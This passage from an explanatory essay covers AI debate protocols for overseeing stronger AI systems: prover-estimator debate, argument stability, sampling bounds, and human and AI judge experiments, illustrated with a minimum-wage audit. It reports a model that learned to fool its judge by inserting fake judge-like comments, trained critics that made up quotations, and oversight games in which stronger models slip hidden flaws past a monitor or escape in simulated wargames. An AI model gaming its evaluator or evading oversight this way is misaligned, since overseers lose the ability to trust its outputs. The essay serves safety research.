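An auditor only needs to catch hidden mistakes that could overturn the conclusion, and many long arguments would survive a few mistakes. Since 2025, researchers have designed debate protocols that reward these robust arguments and prevent dishonest debaters from benefiting from more fragile ones.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

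In the debates described so far, Bob has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol in which he only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate goes like this:

1. Bob gives a probability that Alice's main claim is true.
2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
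3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. He can make it depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different probability for the claim than the one he gave before, Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and Alice's score depends on how that answer compares with Bob's probability.

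Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise every round. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a 15-dollar minimum wage would eliminate over a million jobs. Alice says this is too low and lists her sub-claims. If Bob's probabilities for them imply a 70 percent chance, Alice gains 0.4 times the stake on average. If she had said it was too high, she would have lost the same amount on average.

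Now suppose Alice is lying. Her argument needs all 1,000 of its sub-claims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says her main claim has no chance of being true. He then gives each sub-claim a 99.9 percent chance and adds that exactly one of them is false. These estimates are consistent with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing in step 4.

Alice still has to pick a sub-claim. If she says that 99.9 percent is too low, she has a 999-in-1,000 chance of gaining 0.001 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 0.999, so her expected gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". She could have profited if Bob had treated the sub-claims as independent, because 1,000 independent claims that are each 99.9 percent likely have a 37 percent chance of all being true, and Bob had put that chance at zero.

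Most obfuscated arguments will be less tidy, and Bob may not know how many sub-claims are false. The general proof constructs his probabilities by starting with arbitrary ones and repeatedly adjusting them to remove a way Alice could profit. Each adjustment brings the probabilities closer to the truth by at least some minimum amount, so the process must stop. When it does, Alice cannot tell Bob's probabilities from the truth well enough to profit.

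Nobody could carry out this process, because every adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists and that he could follow it with a limited amount of extra computing, so training would still have to find that strategy. The extra computing grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, since Bob may need a probability for every combination of true and false. Twenty sub-claims have about a million combinations.

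### Why an honest prover needs stability

The protocol must also reward Alice when she is honest. Suppose her main claim is true and she supports it with 100 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. Bob falsely says the main claim has no chance of being true. He can stay consistent by giving each sub-claim a 99 percent chance and saying that exactly one is false, which puts him off by only one percentage point on each. If Alice splits one of them into another 100, he can be off by a hundredth of a point on each. After five rounds, his error on each claim has shrunk from 1 to one in 10 billion. Alice can gain almost nothing by pointing out an error that small, so she does no better than a liar whose flaw nobody can find.

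An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which a large error about the conclusion requires a fairly large error about some sub-claim. This property is called stability. One step of an argument is stable with parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) if

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × (the largest probability that any one sub-claim is wrong),

however the errors are correlated. A smaller ρ means a more stable step. If ρ is 4, a Bob who is completely wrong about the main claim must be off by at least 1/4 on some sub-claim, then by at least 1/16 on some sub-claim of that one, and so on. The stakes rise fourfold each round to make up for this, so when Bob finally has to match a person's judgement, an honest Alice gains more than she could have lost earlier.

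The protocol's designers corrected this definition in a July 2026 revision to fix an error in the theorem published in June 2025. The original definition limited the conditional probability that a sub-claim was wrong, given any set of answers to the earlier ones. The new one limits the marginal probability, which is each sub-claim's overall chance of being wrong.

The two definitions can give opposite results when errors occur together. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a claim, the claim holds if a majority do, and each supporting study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Overturning the majority takes 17 errors, which will practically never happen if the errors are independent. But suppose there is a 4 percent chance that a random 17 of the supporting studies, about a quarter, are all wrong together. Each study still has about a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion now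 has about a 4 percent chance. This step could count as making errors smaller under the original definition, while under the new one it can make them about four times larger.

An honest Alice earns very little in this protocol, even with a stable argument. With ρ at 4 and a depth of five, the revised proof guarantees her an average of 1/4,096 of the final stake. A liar can expect less, but an auditor would have to average the results of thousands of debates to see the difference.

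### An AI social scientist and 99 papers

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol based on the same idea. In their example, Alice defends a social-science paper written by an AI agent. The paper relies on a statistical assumption, which everyone agrees to accept if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them meet this condition.

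Bob doesn't have to find out which papers Alice is wrong about. She listed two thirds of the papers as supporting the assumption. If she is lying about the majority, the listed papers that are wrong or don't support it must make up at least one sixth of all the papers. So if Bob picks a listed paper at random, he has a chance of at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 of picking a false sub-claim. The value of ρ is 4, the inverse of this chance.

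Suppose Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single false sub-claim would now overturn the majority, and a paper chosen at random from the 50 may have only a 1-in-50 chance of being the false one. Here ρ is 50. To be sure, Bob would have to check all 50 papers.

Before the debate, Alice and Bob agree on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for ρ. Alice states her sub-claims and says whether each is true, and her answers must imply her claim. Bob then calculates ρ. If it is above the limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random and Alice defends it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

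To calculate ρ, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If Alice lists 50 of 99 papers, a single error overturns the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If she lists 66, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each paper needs a weight of only 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. In a very large literature split in the same proportion, ρ would be 4.

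Bob also uses the weights to decide how often to pick each sub-claim. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires both the majority of papers and one government survey to be right. The survey needs a weight of 1, because an error there would be enough to overturn the conclusion. The weights add up to about 4.9, so Bob picks the survey about a fifth of the time and divides his other picks among 66 papers.

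If each of these claims rests on further claims, the chance of following a lie to the end is at least (1/ρ)^n over n rounds. With five rounds and ρ at 4, that is at least 1 in 1,024. The complete argument would have 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom. To catch a lie with 99 percent probability, the two sides might have to repeat the debate about 4,700 times, with one human judgement each time. At ten minutes per judgement, one person would need about 780 hours, whereas judging all 9.5 billion claims would take nearly 800,000 working years. If the auditor allowed ρ to be as high as 50, the worst-case chance would drop to 1 in 312.5 million, and most of the advantage over judging every claim would be gone.

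This protocol has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, which works only on average over a large set of questions. An AI system trained with prover-estimator debate should be honest on most of those questions, but a legislature may care about one of the small share where it isn't. The new protocol, repeated enough times, catches a lie about any particular question.

Bob's task is also easier to specify in Li and colleagues' protocol. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a winning strategy against every dishonest strategy of Alice's, but it may depend on hers in complicated ways. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Li and colleagues instead make honesty a dominant strategy for both players, meaning that it works whatever the other does, and they expect this to make training more stable.

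### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol uses close to the fewest human answers possible if anyone can question human judgement but nobody can inspect how it works. If every step of an argument has a ρ of at least 4 and there are five rounds, a checker needs at least 820 human answers to be right at least 90 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. This holds even if Bob is honest, sees the whole argument, and chooses the questions.

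The case of one round and the 66 papers shows why. Whatever method the checker uses, Alice can be wrong about the quarter of the papers it is least likely to look at. If the checker asks about only one paper, it has at most about a one-in-four chance of noticing. With more rounds, the same thing happens inside each false sub-claim, and the chances of noticing are multiplied together.

Li and colleagues count the questions that Bob and the judge need together when Bob has no better way to find the error. Their bound therefore limits how much work Bob can save, even where the judge's part is small. This is consistent with the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge can settle a debate over a trillion-gate circuit by reading 43 bits, because in that debate Bob has unlimited computing power and can find the faulty gate himself.

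A protocol could avoid the bound by inspecting how people make judgements, rather than treating those judgements as a black box. Sum-check relies on inspecting computer programs in this way, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. They also suggest that Bob might use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, though nobody has shown how.

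Stability may even make the second debater unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that we can rely on having two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. Their verifier questions a single prover about a computation that consults people many times. If the result would be the same even with 1 percent of the human answers wrong, the verifier needs to check on the order of 100 answers, however many the computation uses. This version assumes that the prover lacks the computing power to break standard cryptography.

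No single-prover method of this sort can work for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, and explain that if the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Li and colleagues show that the condition for a single prover is a special case of their own condition, in which Bob gives every answer the same weight. Unlike the single-prover method, their protocol also lets Alice break up her argument during the debate.

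### Claims that are true but delicate

Neither debate protocol needs stability for soundness. If Alice makes an unstable argument for a false claim, she gains almost nothing in prover-estimator debate and loses in the later protocol. But an unstable argument for a true claim does just as badly. For example, a long mathematical proof is correct only if every step is, so ρ equals the number of steps. Lean can check such a proof, but a debate about a legal or economic argument with the same structure would end at once.

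Short chains can pass. A claim that depends on four sub-claims, all necessary, has a ρ of 4, the same as the two-thirds majority. But the protocol saves no work in this case, because after five rounds the argument has 4^5 = 1,024 claims at the bottom and the protocol needs on the order of 1,024 debates. A person could have judged every claim instead. The protocol saves work only when the argument is redundant, with Alice having many more sub-claims than she needs.

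Few real arguments are redundant at every step, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this among its open research problems. An analyst may have to define a vague question before collecting several kinds of evidence, and a mistake in the definition could ruin everything that follows. For the minimum wage, Alice has to decide whether a worker whose hours fall from 40 to 10 has lost a job. If she defines job loss badly, even thousands of studies cannot make up for it. The theorems assume that these delicate parts are known to everyone, including Bob, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It suggests that accidental mistakes may do less damage than strategic ones, in which case ruling out only the strategic ones might require less stability.

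Alice also has to know the answer to every sub-claim. Geoffrey Irving, who helped design prover-estimator debate, explained that without this requirement anyone could make an argument redundant with a mathematical trick. The trick is to encode the argument as a polynomial, as in sum-check, which spreads the evidence over many new questions that Alice might have no idea how to answer. Similarly, if she has an expert's intuition that she cannot put into words, she may not know the answers to the sub-claims that would support it.

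### Barnes's reservations

The mathematics of prover-estimator debate impressed Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments. But in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the protocol should not much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She thought it did not solve the examples in her original report, and she found the accompanying paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

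Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked Barnes why she was not more encouraged. The new result showed that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, since a liar can no longer benefit from them. Barnes replied that she had always seen them as a completeness problem, and that the hard part was distinguishing them from honest arguments with the same structure.

Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Honest debaters can't always do this. In Paul Christiano's example, an AI system that learns to translate without ever seeing a translation may know what a sentence means without having any compact argument for it. But Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics,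 and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

She also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters would notice a flaw if there was one. A mathematician defending a proof can often tell at a glance whether a proposed lemma is right, even if the full justification is too long for a judge, but nobody could do this for a claim about the factors of RSA-2048. A protocol that distinguished the two cases could accept some honest arguments that are long and unstable when written out for laypeople.

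Irving agreed with all of this and said his group wanted more experiments with human debaters and more sets of questions designed to reveal obfuscation, because the experiments since Barnes's had been too weak to detect it. Barnes asked for well-trained judges and for tests of whether debate gets the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers often test only whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau proposed asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the textbook hidden from the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau was not sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

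So the theorem doesn't show how often a true claim has a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge this, and can guarantee stability only when enough independent evidence supports each human judgement.

### Eleven studies that may count as two

The method for producing stability goes back to John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If three people each have a 90 percent chance of judging a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97.2 percent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 90 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people or rephrasing the question. This would help with carelessness but not with a misconception that everyone shares.

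The same problem affects studies. Suppose n studies estimate the same elasticity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If m studies had independent errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of studies:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

No number of studies with correlation r can be worth more than 1/r independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 100.

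| Number of studies | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 99 | 99 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

CBO's 11 studies would count as fewer than two independent studies if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Minimum-wage studies can share errors in many ways, because they may examine the same increases in the same states, use the same surveys, and choose comparison groups similarly. An AI system could add thousands of analyses, but if they all used the same few dozen increases, they might barely raise the effective number of independent studies.

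Estimating r is also difficult. If every study misses the truth by the same amount, their results will agree closely, just as they would if every study were accurate. To tell these cases apart, the judge would have to know how the researchers worked and where their data came from. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person who receives three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

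Li and colleagues' sampling does not require errors to be independent, since their definition of ρ allows any correlation. But the debate only establishes what a person would conclude after judging every paper. If the person would accept 66 papers with the same undetectable flaw, Bob can sample as many as he likes and find nothing wrong. Irving made a similar point when a reader asked about systematic human bias, describing debate as a faster way to evaluate a huge argument that people could in principle judge piece by piece. If their biases would lead them to the wrong conclusion that way, debate may lead them to the same conclusion faster.

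### Which minimum-wage conclusions are stable

CBO's most stable conclusion about the 15-dollar option is that more people would get a raise than would lose a job. It expected 17 million raises and 1.3 million lost jobs. Even at 3.7 million lost jobs, the top of its likely range, there would be more than four raises for every lost job. Many individual estimates could be wrong without changing that conclusion.

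The conclusion that employers respond only weakly is much more sensitive to errors. Six of CBO's 11 studies found an elasticity of −0.20 or weaker. If Alice argues that most studies support a weak response, an error in any one of those six would overturn her majority. Here ρ is 6, so the protocol saves little compared with reading all 11 studies.

The wording of a claim can also affect its stability. Suppose Alice divides workers into 1,000 groups and says that each would lose at least 1,000 jobs, and that no group would in fact gain any. If she concludes that the country would lose at least half a million jobs, more than half of her sub-claims must be false for her to be wrong, so ρ is about 2. If she concludes that it would lose at least 990,000, 11 false sub-claims are enough, so ρ is about 91. Multiplied over five rounds with the same ρ, these become 32 and about 6 billion.

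These rules would also have stopped Alice's earlier argument that a higher minimum wage causes no job losses because supermarkets hire the displaced workers. Total losses are exactly zero only if all 10,000 sub-claims hold, so ρ is 10,000 and she loses at once. She could weaken her conclusion to "fewer than 100,000 jobs lost", which might survive many small errors. But the false sub-claim about supermarkets would still overturn it, so Bob would have to give that sub-claim a weight of 1 and would pick it far more often than most others.

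A net benefit close to zero is unstable because it is a small difference between large numbers. If the gains are 100 billion dollars and the losses are 99 billion, an error of just over 1 percent in either figure can reverse the recommendation. By CBO's estimate, families below the poverty line would gain about half as much as the others would lose, so the gains and losses cancel out if a dollar is worth twice as much to a poor family. If it is worth 2.1 times as much, the option has a small net benefit, but a 5 percent smaller gain for poor families would turn that into a net loss. If it is worth 5 times as much, their gain would have to be more than 60 percent smaller to do so. The stability of the recommendation therefore depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poor family, which is a value judgement that neither debater can settle with evidence.

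An honest Alice could still defend the claim that the net benefit is within 10 billion dollars of zero. That claim might be true and stable, but a legislator who has to vote yes or no would learn only that the analysis does not favour either side by much.

Even the claim about half a million jobs is less secure than a ρ of 2 suggests. If Alice calculated the losses in all 1,000 groups from the same elasticity, the sub-claims could all be false. In that case, any sub-claim Bob picked would be false, and the debate would soon reach the elasticity. The judge would then have to decide how strongly employers respond to a forced raise, using only the 11 studies.

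## Experiments with weak judges and stronger debaters

The debate theorems assume that the judge answers the last question correctly. Researchers have tested this by having people and weaker AI models judge debates and measuring how often they reach the right answer.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) provided an early model for these tests in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They let people consult an unreliable chatbot about hard questions, and these people did substantially better than either they or the chatbot did alone. Later experiments mostly compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge with no opponent. In the usual version, the consultant has to defend the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. The experimenters know whether the assigned answer is right, but the judge does not.

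### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. When people debated, judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when a single person acted as consultant. When AI models took these roles, judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy, which is no detectable difference. The AI debaters quoted much less of the story than people did, and 35 percent of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3 percent for people.

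AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), published about three months later. The non-expert human judges in this study also could not see the text, and they reached up to 88 percent accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate against itself and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled.

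These gains may come mostly from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge checking arguments. If the question is why a character left home, and one sentence in the story gives the reason, the honest debater only has to quote that sentence. A judge who could read the story would not need the debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of that advantage came from finding evidence.

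Finding evidence still helps an auditor. For example, a debater could tell a busy legislator that CBO left out local minimum wages and quote the page that says so. But no hidden page would have settled whether comparing the two neighbouring counties was fair.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges and extended the experiments beyond texts hidden from the judge to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. But the gains were smaller when the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate was often little better than letting the judge answer alone.

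Consultancy can also be too weak a baseline. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in an earlier study had sided with the consultant about 90 percent of the time. A judge that does so whether the consultant is right or wrong will be correct in 90 percent of cases when the consultant is right and 10 percent when the consultant is wrong, which averages to 50 percent. Debate could beat that simply by making the judge less gullible. Michael added that the result held when his group repeated the work with a better-calibrated judge.

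### Five pairs of models on code and logic

Elasky and his co-authors designed their experiment to avoid both problems. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and neither debater has to defend an answer it considers wrong. A stronger model, the proposer, solves the problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic.

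They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where a program can check every answer. They did not score the judges by simple accuracy, because a judge that accepts everything would look good whenever most answers are right. They used F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

For the verdict "correct", precision (P) is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of P and R, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70 percent, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

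Debate raised macro-F1 in three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The table also gives the share of problems each model solved alone. The last column shows how often, in the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
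|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant | 67% → 53% |

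Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in all three successful pairings, and neither held in the two failed ones. First, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. Second, the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, whereas the judges in the failed pairings mostly summarised it as testimony.

Every debater was better at checking answers than at finding them, including the two whose judges gained nothing, so this gap did not predict which pairings of judge and debater would benefit. For an auditor, it matters more whether the critic is better at checking than the auditor is.

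Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often. On average, debate therefore improved soundness with little loss of completeness. Consultancy mostly made judges more inclined to agree with the consultant. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, so extra computation alone does not explain the critic's benefit.

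Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first response reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. This seems to be only weak evidence against protocols that narrow a dispute over many rounds, because those protocols are for arguments too long for the judge to read. Here the judge could read the whole solution and check a possible mistake as soon as the critic pointed to it.

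The judges in the successful pairings also scored within three points of the critic, so they learned little beyond what the critic knew. That is fine if the critic is honest, and this one had no particular reason to mislead them, since it was free to agree or disagree. The experiment is closer to getting a second opinion than to judging a debate, and it does not show what would happen if the critic were defending a false answer.

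The researchers warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so the researchers could not fully separate their two conditions from differences in general ability. In the paper, they say that the judge's raw capability does not predict the split, but in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they updated in June 2026 with a mathematics experiment, they say that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of capability. They hope that debate will also help with open-ended work, such as finding a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal, but they have not tested that.

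### Human judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a policy dispute. The experiment used claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific papers. The researchers recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 with sceptical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy arguing one side, and answered again.

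Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after | Debate's final advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7, not significant |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, but this is because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges better.

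A consultant arguing for the wrong answer often misled the judge. In 140 consultancies where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent of judges were still right at the end. When the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75 percent of judges switched to the right answer. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies.

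Debate also gave judges a more realistic idea of how much they knew. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the truth, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and worse after consultancies, in which they heard a single AI adviser, scoring 0.335.

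The hidden-text problem partly remains here. The AI debaters had relevant scientific sources, and their judges mostly learned about these from the debate. The claims were also about things that scientists had already studied. Judges did not have to answer the kind of question a legislator would have when deciding whether to require masks, such as how many people would wear them and how that would affect infections.

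*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study in which the debaters had no hidden text. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. The study had 507 human judges across five set-ups, and about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

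In the basic set-up, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and stayed roughly unchanged with consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group's gain is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final difference of nine points between them could easily be due to chance, and 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start below 50 percent, so any judges who were guessing would probably have done better the second time even without a debate.

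Other results from the study are more useful to an auditor. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Across two of the set-ups, individual judges were right 61 percent of the time after a debate, but those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time. Only 28 percent of judges were that confident, so an office that acted on confident verdicts alone would leave most questions open.

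AI judges had mixed results. When not instructed to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, which left less for a debate to add. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

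No debate experiment from 2026 seems to have asked judges about forecasts, economics or public policy. The COVID-19 study remains the nearest substitute.

### Training debaters to win

All of these experiments except the one by Arnesen and his co-authors used debate to judge finished answers. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a training method, and training is a harder test because it gives a system thousands of chances to discover what its judge gets wrong.

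In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution, and its verdict determined the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

With no opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When training was 30 percent complete, it was inserting comments that looked as if they came from the judge about 90 percent of the time. In the debate version, the model played both a solver and a critic, and the critic gained whatever the solver lost. The judge's accuracy then stayed about the same for much longer. The solver's accuracy did not collapse, and it peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the real answers.

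The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's arguments to make this work. In early trials its criticisms kept getting longer, which swayed the judge, and the critic won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debaters trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge. Telling the critic to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions made no difference in the end, because the reward for winning trained it to find fault with everything.

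The critic began to make up quotations when the judge was weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply then helped a lot, though it had made no difference with the stronger judge. So the finding that rebuttals add nothing may hold only for judges that can check the criticism themselves.

In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic directly. It quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. Similarly, a critic could correctly identify an analysis as wrong but fail to convince the auditor.

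### How success falls as the gap widens

Experiments with today's models might be a good guide when an AI system is only slightly more capable than its judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens when the gap is larger. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard and a stronger Houdini that tries to get past the Guard. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis.

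They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard wins only 1 game in 11. A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general rating, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. They assumed that a model's game rating stays flat until its general rating is high enough for it to play at all, then rises steadily with the general rating until the model plays as well as possible. Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game.

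In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage over them. This is probably because the honest debater gets stronger along with the dishonest one. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but the judge's ability made little difference on a fourth.

The researchers then extended these trends to nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90 percent of the time would work together only 73 percent of the time. With the best number of steps, they estimated the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points:

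| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The 51.7 percent for debate is barely better than chance. Engels and colleagues note that a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games, which helps explain why debate seems far ahead of them. The estimates fall further for stronger systems, but in debate they level off at about 50 percent because a judge can do that well by guessing.

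These numbers depend on straight lines fitted to a few models that the researchers had told to be deceptive, so they should not be read as the odds that a real audit would fail. The backdoor result is also more encouraging than its low number suggests. More capable models were better at writing hidden flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to fool the Guard than those of weaker models.

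Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps most when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. A judge about as good as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a much weaker one cannot follow their arguments. This would fit the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues and most of the AI judges in Carro's study. It fits the human judges in Carro's study less well, since they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters and still improved. If the pattern is real, an audit office could use an intermediate model to judge a superhuman prover, but it would also need a way to check the intermediate model.

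### Only questions with an answer key

Every percentage in these experiments depends on someone knowing the right answer. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that the tasks that need this kind of oversight are by definition the ones that people struggle to evaluate. Researchers therefore have to create an artificial gap between the judge and the answer by hiding a text from the judge, recruiting judges who don't know the subject, or using a small model as the judge on problems that a computer can mark.

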